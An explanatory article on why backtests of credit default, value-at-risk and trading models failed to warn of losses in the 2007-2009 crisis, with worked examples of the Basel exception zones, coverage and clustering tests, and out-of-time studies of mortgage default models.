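# How backtests of credit, value-at-risk and trading models misled in 2007 to 2009 and in 2020

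## How models were tested on past data before 2007

A backtest checks a model's predictions or decisions against past data with known outcomes. Banks, lenders and investment funds run backtests before they trust a model with real money, and bank supervisors have included them in capital rules since the late 1990s. Relying on a backtest means assuming that later conditions will resemble those in the data. In 2007 to 2009, and again in 2020, conditions changed abruptly, and many models that had passed their tests went wrong. Better tests would have exposed some of those errors beforehand, but no test on past data could have exposed the rest. Telling the two kinds of error apart matters to anyone who relies on testing before use, including developers of AI systems.

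By 2007, financial firms relied on backtests for automated decisions about whether to grant a loan, how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, and which securities a fund buys and sells.

### What a backtest compares

A credit default model estimates the probability that a borrower will stop repaying. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes how one is used for credit cards. The lender fits a scoring model to past loans and applies the fitted weights to an applicant's credit bureau file. Software can then use the score to approve or reject the application and set the price, almost at once. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told them in 1997 guidance that the first scoring models dated back more than 50 years and that their use had increased tremendously. According to *Development and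 Validation of Credit-Scoring Models* (Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues), lenders wanted the models in order to standardise credit decisions and automate them as far as possible.

The usual form is a logistic regression:

probability of default = exp(Xβ) / (1 + exp(Xβ))

X contains what the lender knows when it makes the loan, such as the borrower's credit score, the debt-to-income ratio and the ratio of the loan to the house's value, and β contains the weights on these factors. Kiefer and Mayock count a mortgage as defaulted if, within 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or the loan reaches foreclosure or a similar end. The backtest compares the predicted number of defaults with the actual number.

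Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, here 1 percent unless otherwise noted. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is called an exception. A backtest compares each day's forecast with the profit or loss that followed. VaR also helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) sets out the US formula. It requires a bank to hold the larger of its latest ten-day VaR and a multiple of its average ten-day VaR over the past 60 days, plus an amount for credit risk. The multiple is at least three, so a bank whose ten-day VaR averages $30 million needs at least $90 million.

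A quantitative trading strategy is a rule that turns data into orders. One such rule is to buy each month the stocks that look cheapest relative to their companies' accounts and bet against those that look most expensive. Testers apply the rule to past prices and add up the profit it would have earned. They usually summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that earns 8 percent a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 16 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

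The strategy backtest is the least tied to real outcomes, because it measures trades nobody made, while the other comparisons use actual defaults and the bank's actual profits and losses. The tester has to assume what prices the fund would have traded at and that its own orders would not have moved them. The measured Sharpe ratio is also noisy. An average return over T years has a standard error equal to the yearly standard deviation divided by √T, so a modest Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T. With ten years of data that is 0.32, so a measured ratio of 0.5 is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. A researcher who tries many rules and keeps the best one inflates the ratio further.

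### Three changes that can break a fitted model

Analysts fit a model to data from one period and use it in a later one. By then, the inputs, their relation to the outcome, or the way the outcome is recorded may have changed.

If a lender whose applicants mostly have good credit scores starts accepting applications through brokers, the share of applicants with poor scores may rise from 10 to 30 percent. Defaults will then rise, but if each score still carries the same risk as before, the model's predicted default rate will rise too and stay accurate. A change in inputs makes the predictions less accurate mainly when the new applicants are unlike anyone in the old data.

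A fall in house prices changes the relation between a borrower's application and her risk of default. Before the fall, a borrower who put down 5 percent and then lost her job could sell the house and repay the loan. Afterward, the sale no longer covers the debt, and she defaults. Her application is the same in both cases, so the model gives the same prediction. For example, it might still predict a 2 percent risk when the true risk for people like her has risen to 6 percent.

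Or suppose the lender lets struggling borrowers skip six payments and reports their accounts as up to date. None of them reaches 90 days past due, so recorded defaults drop even though the borrowers are no better able to pay.

A lender can detect a change in its applicants within weeks by comparing them with earlier ones. It can detect a change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default only after enough loans have had time to go bad. If it only compares predictions with recorded defaults, it may never detect a change in how defaults are recorded, because the comparison relies on those same records.

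A regime change is a sudden change in the conditions that produce the data, after which relationships estimated from earlier data no longer hold. A rapid fall in house prices is one example. A regime change may be foreseeable, and a lender with records of an earlier fall in prices could have tested its model on those records.

### The Basel count of exceptions

VaR had the most formal test. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national regulators write into their own rules, published it in January 1996 as the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. Each quarter, a bank counts the exceptions in its most recent 250 trading days. Four or fewer put the model in the green zone, and the capital multiplier stays at 3.00. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put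 it in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to 4.00 almost automatically.

The last three columns below give the chance of each result if a model's true exception rate is 1 percent (a correct model), 2 percent or 3 percent. They follow from the Basel Committee's figures.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer (green) | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
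| 5 (yellow) | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 (yellow) | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 (yellow) | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 (yellow) | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 (yellow) | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

If the days are independent and the true rate of exceptions is p, the number of exceptions in 250 days follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For a correct model, with p at 1 percent, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent, which add up to 89.2 percent. A bank with a correct model therefore has five or more exceptions, and lands outside the green zone, in about 11 percent of years. A bank whose model has a true rate of 3 percent,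 three times what it should be, still lands in the green zone in about 13 percent of years. At 2 percent, it does so in 44 percent of years.

An error of that size leaves a bank with too little capital. If returns follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days and 1.88 on 3 percent. A bank that reports the smaller figure as its 1 percent VaR therefore holds about 20 percent too little capital. Campbell puts the shortfall at 27 percent for a distribution with more extreme days.

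The Basel Committee concluded from these error rates that no single cut-off could both accept good models and reject bad ones, so it used zones. It set the size of the penalties by similar reasoning. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2 percent. On a normal distribution, the 1 percent loss is about 1.14 times the 2 percent loss, and 3 × 1.14 is roughly 3.4.

Backtest results also depended on which profit and loss was compared with VaR. VaR covers the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, whereas the bank's reported result for the next day also includes fees and the effects of that day's trading. If those positions lose $11 million against a VaR of $10 million, but the bank earns $3 million in fees, the reported loss is $8 million and there is no exception. The Basel Committee urged banks to develop the ability to test against both the actual result and a hypothetical one, with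 the previous day's positions held constant. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a later US rule that counts only the hypothetical result.

The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that markets may shift so that earlier estimates of volatility and correlation no longer fit, and that "no value-at-risk model will be immune from this type of problem". After a major shift, a bank might have ten exceptions in a short time, all with the same cause. A supervisor could then simply require the bank to update its model as fast as possible, though the Committee wanted this leniency only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The supervisor would have to decide whether a market shift or a faulty model had caused the exceptions, since either could produce ten.

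### Coverage and clustering

Coverage is whether exceptions occur as often as the model says they should. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test of it. With x exceptions in T days and a promised rate p, the statistic is

LR = 2 ln { [(1 − x/T)^(T − x) × (x/T)^x] / [(1 − p)^(T − x) × p^x] }

The numerator is the probability of the bank's record if the true rate equals the observed one, x/T, and the denominator is the probability of the same record at the promised rate. The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as the observed rate rises above or falls below the promised one, so a bank can also fail for having too few exceptions. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm rejects the model when the statistic exceeds 3.84, the cut-off given in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (Lopez,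 1999).

Over 250 days, with a promised exception rate of 1 percent, the test statistic is 1.96 for five exceptions, 3.56 for six and 5.50 for seven. A model fails at seven exceptions, whereas the Basel yellow zone starts at five, so this test is less likely to catch a faulty model. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation that one year of data gives a 65 percent chance of catching a model with a true exception rate of 3 percent. Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90 percent, but a faulty model may then stay in use longer before anyone has evidence against it.

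Neither Kupiec's formula nor the Basel count depends on when the exceptions happen. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) introduced a framework that accounts for their timing. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2007) states the principle that nothing a risk manager knows when making the forecast should help to predict an exception. If yesterday's exception makes another one more likely today, today's VaR is too low. Clustering of exceptions in time is a sign that the model adapts too slowly.

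To run the test, write each exception as a 1 and every other day as a 0, and sort the days by what happened the day before. Let T01 be the number of exceptions that follow a quiet day and T11 the number that follow another exception, with T00 and T10 for the quiet days that follow each. Let π01 be the exception rate after quiet days and π11 the rate after exceptions. The likelihood of the record is then

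(1 − π01)^T00 × π01^T01 × (1 − π11)^T10 × π11^T11

The tester calculates this once with the two observed rates and once with a single rate for all days. The tester then doubles the logarithm of the ratio of the first result to the second, and again compares the answer with 3.84.

For example, a bank with four exceptions in 250 days keeps its multiplier of 3.00, and its Kupiec statistic is 0.77, too low to reject the model. If the four exceptions fall on widely separated days in the middle of the year, the clustering statistic is 0.13. If they fall on four consecutive days, it is 23.5, because three of the four exceptions were followed by another the next day. Campbell remarks that four such losses in a row may be stronger evidence of poor risk management than eight spread out evenly, although only the eight would raise the bank's capital requirement.

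A tester can add the two statistics together to check coverage and clustering at once, with a cut-off of 5.99, but this joint test can be less likely to detect a fault in only one of them. Campbell gives the example of a 5 percent VaR with correct coverage, where the chance of an exception is 20 percent on the day after an exception and only 4.2 percent after any other day. With a year of data, the joint test detects the problem 50 percent of the time and the clustering test alone 56 percent, both low rates for such a large fault. The clustering test also compares only neighbouring days, so it can miss a model in which one exception makes another more likely a week later. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between exceptions instead. In one setting, it detected a bad model 46 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the day-to-day test.

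### Historical simulation

Clustering was a concern because of how most banks calculated VaR. In historical simulation, a bank applies the market moves of a past window, often the last 250 trading days, to today's positions and takes the VaR from the worst of the resulting losses. Perignon and Smith (2010), in *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, found it by far the most popular method from 1996 to 2005. Its advantage is that the bank need not assume a shape for the distribution of returns, which is useful because actual returns have more extreme days than the normal distribution allows. But it gives every day in the window the same weight, 1/250 for a 250-day window, although volatile days come in runs.

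Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, tested the method on the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. For a portfolio of US stocks, the VaR was essentially the same the day after the crash as on the day itself. With a 250-day window, the 1 percent VaR is the third-worst return. The crash became the worst return, so the old second-worst became the third-worst, and it happened to be close to the return it replaced. In an invented example, if the three worst losses before the crash were 4.0, 3.1 and 3.0 percent, the VaR would rise from 3.0 to 3.1 percent, however large the crash.

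A portfolio that bet against the market made a great deal of money on the day of the crash, and its VaR did not rise either, because historical simulation takes account only of the worst returns. Pritsker also proved more generally that if a 1 percent VaR is correct today, there is a 99 percent probability that historical simulation will not raise it tomorrow, even if the true risk has increased.

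Some other methods adapt faster, such as GARCH, a volatility model that gives recent shocks more weight. Its simplest form estimates today's variance as a constant, plus a fraction of yesterday's squared return and a fraction of yesterday's variance. A large move in either direction therefore raises the next day's estimate.

Campbell measured how often a year of backtesting would expose historical simulation's slow response to changes in volatility. Campbell generated 1,000 artificial years in which volatility rose and fell much as it does in stock markets, and applied Kupiec's test to the historical simulation VaR in each. The test rejected the model in 11.8 percent of the years, compared with the 5 percent in which it should reject a correct model by chance. Testing several loss levels at once raised the figure only to 14.8 percent. When Campbell instead understated the true volatility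 by a quarter every day, Kupiec's test caught the error in 79.7 percent of years. Supervisors thus had little chance of catching a bank whose VaR was too high in quiet months and too low in rough ones, though they could expect to catch one whose VaR was always a quarter too low.

### Ranking power and calibration in credit models

Lenders used other statistics for default models. The share of loans a model classified correctly would have been misleading on its own, because defaults are rare. Kiefer and Mayock point out that if 10 percent of borrowers default, a model that never predicts a default is right 90 percent of the time.

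Most of the standard measures assess ranking power, which is how well a score orders borrowers from riskier to safer, whatever the overall level of default. Calibration is how closely the predicted number of defaults matches the actual number. A model can lose calibration and still rank borrowers well, as the example of ten borrowers below shows. Their predicted probabilities add up to exactly two defaults.

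| Borrower | Predicted probability of default | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | default | default |
| 2 | 40% | repaid | default |
| 3 | 30% | default | default |
| 4 | 25% | repaid | repaid |
| 5 | 20% | repaid | default |
| 6 | 15% | repaid | repaid |
| 7 | 10% | repaid | repaid |
| 8 | 5% | repaid | repaid |
| 9 | 3% | repaid | repaid |
| 10 | 2% | repaid | repaid |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the share of all defaulters and the share of all repayers counted so far, moving down the list from the riskiest borrower. It is measured in percentage points, and 100 means perfect separation. In the ordinary year, the gap is largest after borrower 3, when the count includes both defaulters (100%) and one of the eight repayers (12.5%), so KS is 100 − 12.5 = 87.5.

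The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ordinary year has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The model orders all of them correctly except borrowers 2 and 3, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94.

In the bad year the defaults double. KS slips a little, to 83.3. The AUC goes up, to 23 pairs out of 24, or 0.96. Anyone monitoring those two numbers would conclude that the model was in good health. The expected-versus-actual comparison is another story. Kiefer and Mayock write it as

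100 × (expected defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

which is zero in the ordinary year and −50 in the bad one. The model predicted half the defaults that occurred.

KS and the AUC depend only on the order of the scores. Adding the same positive amount to Xβ for every borrower in the logistic formula raises every probability but leaves the order unchanged. A recession can affect the true risks in much the same way. That is tolerable for a lender that accepts the safest seven of every ten applicants, since it would pick the same seven with or without the recession. But a lender that set its interest rates to cover two defaults in ten would lose money if more borrowers defaulted.

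US supervisors knew of the mismatch before the crisis. At a workshop for banks in February 2006, the OCC explained that lenders generally built their underwriting scores to identify relative risk, but that models for pricing and capital ought to measure absolute risk. It also said that the accepted validation methods mainly assessed discrimination (ranking power). In 2007, Glennon, Kiefer and their co-authors warned that the common methods were likely to fail when the aim was to estimate future default rates accurately.

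Calibration is harder to judge than ranking, which may partly explain why it got less attention. If a model predicts that 20% of borrowers will default and 40% do, the gap could be bad luck among ten borrowers but not among 10,000 independent ones. But a recession affects all borrowers at once, so their defaults are correlated, and a single bad year is in some ways closer to one observation than to 10,000. *Validation of Default Probabilities* shows in an empirical application that a tester who ignores this correlation can reject a model that performs well.

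Lenders also had the population stability index, which requires no data on loan outcomes. It compares the spread of scores among current applicants with the spread in the data used to build the model. The index is the sum over all score bands of (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i), where a_i is the share of current applicants in band i and e_i is the share in the old data. Suppose the old data had 20 percent of borrowers in the low band, 50 percent in the middle and 30 percent in the high band, and current applicants split 35, 45 and 20. The index is then 0.084 + 0.005 + 0.041 = 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. In an example from the 2006 workshop, the OCC used the same comparison of scores to show that a lender was attracting riskier customers. The index is quick and easy to calculate, but it cannot reveal a change in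 the relation between score and default, because defaults do not enter the formula, and it would have stayed at zero in the house-price example.

The workshop materials from the OCC (2006) distinguish a hold-out sample, which the analyst sets aside from the same period as the fitting data, from an out-of-time sample, which comes from a different period. A backtest on data from a later period than the fitting data is an out-of-time test. It is much more demanding than a hold-out test, because if the analyst holds out a random fifth of the loans made in 2003, those loans went through the same economy as the rest.

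At the start of 2007, a lender that counted defaults over the 24 months after a loan was made had complete results only for loans made by the start of 2005. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, home values rose and unemployment fell in the two years after the 2004 loans were made, so the most recent out-of-time test a mortgage lender could run covered good years.

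## Mortgage and credit card default models, 2004 to 2009

US mortgage default models missed about half of the defaults among loans made shortly before the crisis. Several groups of researchers found shortfalls of about that size by fitting models like the ones lenders used and applying them to later loans. According to Kiefer and Mayock, *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2012) fitted a model to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) from 2003 and applied it to those made in 2006. The model predicted roughly 40 percent too few defaults.

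In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009, final version 2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a logistic regression to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs were the borrower's FICO score (the most common US credit score), the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other loan terms. They used it to predict defaults within 24 months for each cohort from 2001 to 2006. The predictions were too low in every year, and the gap grew. The model predicted that about 6.1 percent of the 2004 loans would default, but 13.9 percent did. For the 2006 loans the gap was 25.5 percentage points, although the data ended in May 2008, before many of those loans were 24 months old.

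In 2008, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, ran a similar test on about 3.5 million subprime loans, counting only defaults within 12 months. Of the loans made from 1999 to 2004, 4.60 percent defaulted. A model fitted to those loans predicted that 4.55 percent of the loans made in 2005 and 2006 would default, but 9.28 percent did. The predicted rate was slightly lower for the later loans probably because borrowers' somewhat higher credit scores and lower interest rates offset their smaller down payments. A model fitted to the later loans was off by about as much in the other direction, predicting a default rate of 9.30 percent for the earlier ones.

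### Every training year against every test year

All three studies used subprime loans that lenders had packaged into securities and sold, and none tested loans made after 2006. Kiefer and Mayock included other types of loans and later loans, using monthly payment records from McDash, a database that has covered between 37 and 70 percent of the US mortgage market since 2004. It includes loans that banks kept and loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The table shows some of the cohorts of home-purchase loans.

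| Year of loan | Average FICO score | House prices, next 24 months | Unemployment rate, next 24 months | Defaulted within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 708 | +21% | −16% | 3.5% |
| 2005 | 708 | +7% | −8% | 5.1% |
| 2006 | 705 | −5% | +27% | 8.6% |
| 2007 | 705 | −12% | +106% | 11.8% |
| 2008 | 710 | −10% | +72% | 8.4% |
| 2009 | 717 | −6% | −3% | 3.8% |
| 2015 | 737 | +11% | −16% | 1.4% |

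The changes in unemployment are relative, so +106 percent means the rate slightly more than doubled. Between 2004 and 2007 the average credit score fell by less than four points, while the default rate more than tripled.

Kiefer and Mayock fitted a separate logistic regression to each of the 13 yearly cohorts from 2004 to 2016 and used each model to predict defaults in all 13. They did this separately for purchase and refinance loans, with 169 combinations for each. In 13 of the combinations, the model predicts defaults in the same data it was fitted to, where a logistic regression's average error is always zero. The other 156 test the model on a different year, sometimes an earlier one.

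For each combination they calculated the expected-versus-actual measure, which is negative when a model predicts too few defaults. The measure cannot fall below −100 but has no upper limit, so a model that predicts five times as many defaults as occur scores +400, while one that predicts a fifth as many scores −80.

The model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults in the 2007 cohort by 37 percent for purchase loans and 52 percent for refinance loans. The 2007 model overpredicted 2006 defaults by 47 and 113 percent, respectively. Errors generally grew with the distance between the years. The 2007 model overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 363 percent, and the 2015 model predicted less than a sixth of the defaults on those from 2007. The same method worked much better in calm years. A model fitted to 2012 purchase loans had errors between −20 and +5 percent for the 2013 to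 2016 cohorts.

A lender in 2007 would have done worse than the 37 percent suggests, because it could not yet have fitted that model. At the start of 2007, the newest cohort with complete outcomes was that of 2004. A lender that expected the 2004 default rate of 3.5 percent to continue would have underestimated defaults on its 2007 purchase loans by 70 percent. For refinance loans, whose default rate rose from 1.7 percent in the 2004 cohort to 12.1 percent in the 2007 cohort, it would have underestimated defaults by 86 percent.

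### Models that knew the future

Kiefer and Mayock also tested whether the models underpredicted defaults only because lenders could not know what would happen to the economy. They fitted a second set of models that included the change in county house prices, county unemployment and mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan. They call these "perfect foresight" models, because a lender would have had to forecast all three paths exactly. Even with this information, the 2006 model underpredicted 2007 defaults by 12 percent for purchase loans and 32 percent for refinance loans.

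They also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each of the 2,000 trees was trained on a random sample of 50,000 defaults and 50,000 other loans, and the forest predicted default if at least 70 percent of the trees did. A forest can fit relationships that a logistic regression is too rigid to capture, so it should have done better if rigidity had caused the errors. It usually did worse, even with perfect foresight. The forest trained on 2007 purchase loans predicted 543 defaults in the 2015 cohort, which had 9,619.

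The forest's counts may also be unreliable because the method does not ensure that the number of loans above its 70 percent threshold matches the number of defaults in another year. The authors trained its trees on samples in which half the loans defaulted, and they chose the threshold because it classified loans well in the 2004 cohort. The resampling cannot be the whole explanation, because forests trained on the original mix of loans were generally even less accurate. Still, the result is weak evidence about machine learning in general, since a method that produced calibrated probabilities might have done better.

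The last experiment tested whether more varied data would help. Kiefer and Mayock trained each model on every cohort except the one it had to predict, so that the data covered both a boom and a bust. These are the errors for the 2007 purchase loans, the cohort with the second-highest default rate of all (the 2007 refinance loans had the highest):

| Model | Without the true economic path | With it |
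|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2006 loans only | −37% | −12% |
| Logistic regression, all other cohorts | −55% | −4% |
| Random forest, all other cohorts | not reported | +216% |

The logistic regression predicted the number of defaults almost exactly when it was trained on varied data and given the true economic path. Varied data alone was not enough, because a model that averages over good and bad years predicts an average year. Across the other cohorts, varied data generally kept the logistic regression from its most extreme errors. Varied data made many of the forest's overpredictions larger but prevented its worst underpredictions. For 2007 refinance loans, the published error of the logistic regression is −79.2 percent both with and without the true path, which may be a misprint.

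The experiment shows the benefit of training on varied data, but a lender in 2007 could not have repeated it because most of the training loans came later. The lender would have needed records from the early 1990s or before to include a bust in its data.

Models of credit card losses had a similar weakness. In *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession*, Canals-Cerdá and Kerr (2014) compared models fitted to periods with and without a serious downturn. Models fitted to data that included a downturn could project losses in line with those card lenders later suffered, while the others could project far too little, by an amount that depended heavily on the form of the model. The choice of economic scenario also had a large effect on projections. Losses rose most, in proportional terms, among borrowers with high credit scores, so a lender could not protect itself simply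 by lending only to its best customers.

### Did lenders change?

Rajan and colleagues blame the errors on a change in how lenders chose borrowers. The share of subprime loans that were securitized, or pooled so that claims on the payments could be sold to investors, rose from about 35 percent in the late 1990s to an average of about 70 percent after 2000. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to look beyond the credit score. A loan officer may learn in an interview that the applicant's job is at risk, or notice that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because an outsider cannot verify it. Investors see only hard information, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and pay the same price whether or not the officer held an interview, so a lender that expects to sell the loan has little reason to pay for the interview.

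Suppose 100 people with a score of 600 apply for a loan, and 20 of them would default. If the lender interviews applicants and rejects ten of those 20, it makes 90 loans and ten default, a rate of 11 percent. Without interviews, it makes all 100 loans and 20 percent default. A model fitted to the loans made with interviews predicts 11 percent for a score of 600, which is too low once the lender stops interviewing, even if the applicants and the economy stay the same.

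This is a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated from past data depend on decisions people made under the conditions of the time, and fail when new conditions lead people to decide differently. Using a model can help change those conditions. Investors relied on default models to value loans they had not examined, which made it easier for lenders to sell loans without examining them either.

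Several findings support this account. The FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3 percent of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. The prediction errors were also largest for the borrowers for whom soft information should matter most, namely those with low scores, those with small down payments and, from 2003 on, those who had not documented their income. A model fitted to the earliest loans made without full documentation had an average error of about zero for similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off.

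That last result also shows that an ordinary out-of-time test could reveal little. A lender that fitted the model to 1997 and 1998 loans and checked it on 1999 loans would have passed it, rightly for the conditions of the time.

Some of the evidence is less clear. The theory implies larger errors for borrowers who had not documented their income, but for 2001 and 2002 loans the errors were about the same for both groups. Unemployment, which the model did not include, was rising in those years. The interest-rate result fits the theory, but the paper acknowledges that credit scores may also have become more accurate as data on subprime borrowers accumulated. It adds that better scores alone would not have made the model underpredict defaults.

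### A wrong relation or a wrong scenario

Gerardi and colleagues put most of the blame on house prices. They split the growth in foreclosures over time into two factors:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first factor, df/dp, is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second, dp/dt, is how prices change over time. A forecaster can be wrong about the relation, df/dp, or about the price scenario, dp/dt. Both mistakes lead to too few predicted defaults. A better backtest may expose an error in the relation, but it cannot predict next year's prices, so the two mistakes need different remedies.

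To find out which mistake the industry had made, the study fitted models to data available at the end of 2004 and then gave them the actual later path of house prices. The model fitted to the loan records that the industry commonly used predicted that 9.3 percent of 2005 loans would default within 36 months, compared with 7.9 percent of 2004 loans. The actual increase was far larger than this predicted 18 percent. Those records came almost entirely from years of rising prices, so the model had to extrapolate how borrowers behave when they owe more than their house is worth.

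Loan records were also misleading because they counted a loan as a success when a struggling borrower refinanced or sold the house, which was possible while prices rose. If a family bought a house in 2002, refinanced in 2003 and 2005, and lost the house in 2007, a database of loans would show two successes and one default, because each refinancing paid off the previous loan, while a database of owners would show one foreclosure.

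Public records of house sales and foreclosures in Massachusetts had neither fault. They tracked owners instead of loans and went back to 1990, early enough to include a bust in which house prices in the state fell more than 20 percent from their 1988 peak. Of people who bought in 1990, 4.8 percent eventually lost their homes, compared with less than 1 percent of those who bought in any year from 1996 to 2002. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that an analyst with data like these and knowledge of future prices would have forecast a large increase in foreclosures starting in 2007.

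The Massachusetts data contained little early evidence about subprime buyers, because few people bought houses with subprime loans before the boom. Such buyers were 3.4 times as likely as other buyers to end in foreclosure, all else equal, in data up to 2004, and 7.3 times as likely in data up to 2007. An analyst in 2005 could have learned that falling house prices cause foreclosures but would have underestimated how much worse subprime buyers would fare.

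Some investment analysts had already estimated how a fall in house prices would affect loan losses. In August 2005, a large investment bank published a report on a typical pool of that year's subprime loans. In a "meltdown" scenario of falling house prices, it calculated losses of 17 percent, close to the 18.3 percent that market prices of such securities implied when Gerardi and colleagues wrote in 2008. But the bank assigned a 5 percent probability to the meltdown and a combined 65 percent to two scenarios in which prices rose. At those odds, the meltdown added less than one percentage point to the expected loss, so the bank's investors still had little reason to worry.

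Its 5 percent probability was a judgment, and one bad outcome cannot prove it wrong, since events that unlikely do happen. A backtest could not have corrected it, because national house prices go through only a few long cycles in a lifetime and the loan data covered part of one.

The studies that used actual later house prices allow a rough estimate of how much each mistake contributed. Using actual prices removes the error in the price scenario, so the remaining forecast error comes from the modeled relation between prices and defaults or from something the model left out.

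| Loans | Error without later conditions | Error with them | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 purchase (Kiefer and Mayock) | 37% of defaults | 12% | about two thirds |
| 2007 refinance (Kiefer and Mayock) | 52% of defaults | 32% | about two fifths |
| 2005 subprime (Rajan and colleagues) | 8.3 points | 4.9 points | about two fifths |
| 2006 subprime (Rajan and colleagues) | 15.1 points | 6.1 points | about three fifths |

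Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to all earlier cohorts for their two rows, which is why the errors are smaller than those of the model they fitted once to the loans of 1997 to 2000. In all four rows, the fitting data include outcomes that a lender could not have seen when making the loans. For example, the model for 2005 loans used defaults on 2004 loans up to the end of 2006. A model fitted only to data available at the time would probably have had larger errors, and the shares might differ too. Still, neither mistake alone can explain the record.

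The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a stress test to set how much capital the two companies had to hold. Both were under government control by September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the test's default model while the capital rule was in force, and that the test's house-price scenario was too mild. Each fault led to a substantial underestimate of losses.

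### Loans made after 2008

Loans made after the crisis provide a check on both accounts, because private securitization had nearly disappeared and house prices soon recovered. Lenders put about 42 percent of new first mortgages into private securities in 2006, but 2 percent in the first nine months of 2019. If only the growth of private securitization had made default models unstable, models fitted and tested after 2008 should have been accurate.

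A perfect foresight model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults in the 2015 cohort by 42 percent for purchase loans and 52 percent for refinance loans. Kiefer and Mayock conclude that the loss of soft information is an unsatisfying explanation for model failure in general. Their result does not rule it out as a cause in 2001 to 2006, since the same kind of error can have different causes in different decades. The larger errors for borrowers who did not provide documents also still need an explanation.

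The account of Gerardi and colleagues fits the results better, but only in part. If prices and defaults have a stable relation, a model fitted to both good and bad years and given the actual path of the economy should predict any cohort well. Kiefer and Mayock's mixed-data model with perfect foresight came fairly close for purchase loans, with errors between −16 and +32 percent for all 13 cohorts. But it failed for refinance loans, overpredicting defaults by 303 percent in the 2014 cohort and 563 percent in the 2015 cohort. Fewer than 1 percent of those loans defaulted, so a small absolute error becomes a large percentage, but a lender that used the model to set prices would still have charged far too much.

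Kiefer and Mayock offer a third explanation, which requires no change in lenders' behavior. Borrowers default when something happens to them after they take out the loan. They may lose their income, or the house may become worth less than the debt. A lender cannot observe these events in advance, so it uses the borrower's characteristics at the time of the loan as a stand-in. In a simplified linear form, with D for default, E for the triggering event, x for a characteristic such as the loan-to-value ratio, and s for the year of the loan:

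D = β0 + β1 E + error

E = δ0(s) + δ1(s) x + error

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a weight on x of β1 × δ1(s). The effect of the event on default, β1, may never change, but δ1(s) depends on what happens to house prices after year s. It is close to zero when prices rise quickly, because even a borrower with no down payment soon owes less than the house is worth. It is large when prices fall, because the size of the down payment then determines who ends up owing more than the house is worth.

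In a survey that has followed the same US households since 1968, a loan-to-value ratio ten percentage points higher raised a household's chance of owing more than its house was worth two years later by about one percentage point around 2000 and by 5.3 points in 2009. The weights on loan-to-value ratios in the default models also rose and later fell. Compared with a purchase loan of at most 60 percent of the house's value, a loan for the full price added 7.5 percentage points to the risk of default in the 2004 cohort, 17.6 points in the 2007 cohort and 0.9 points in the 2016 cohort.

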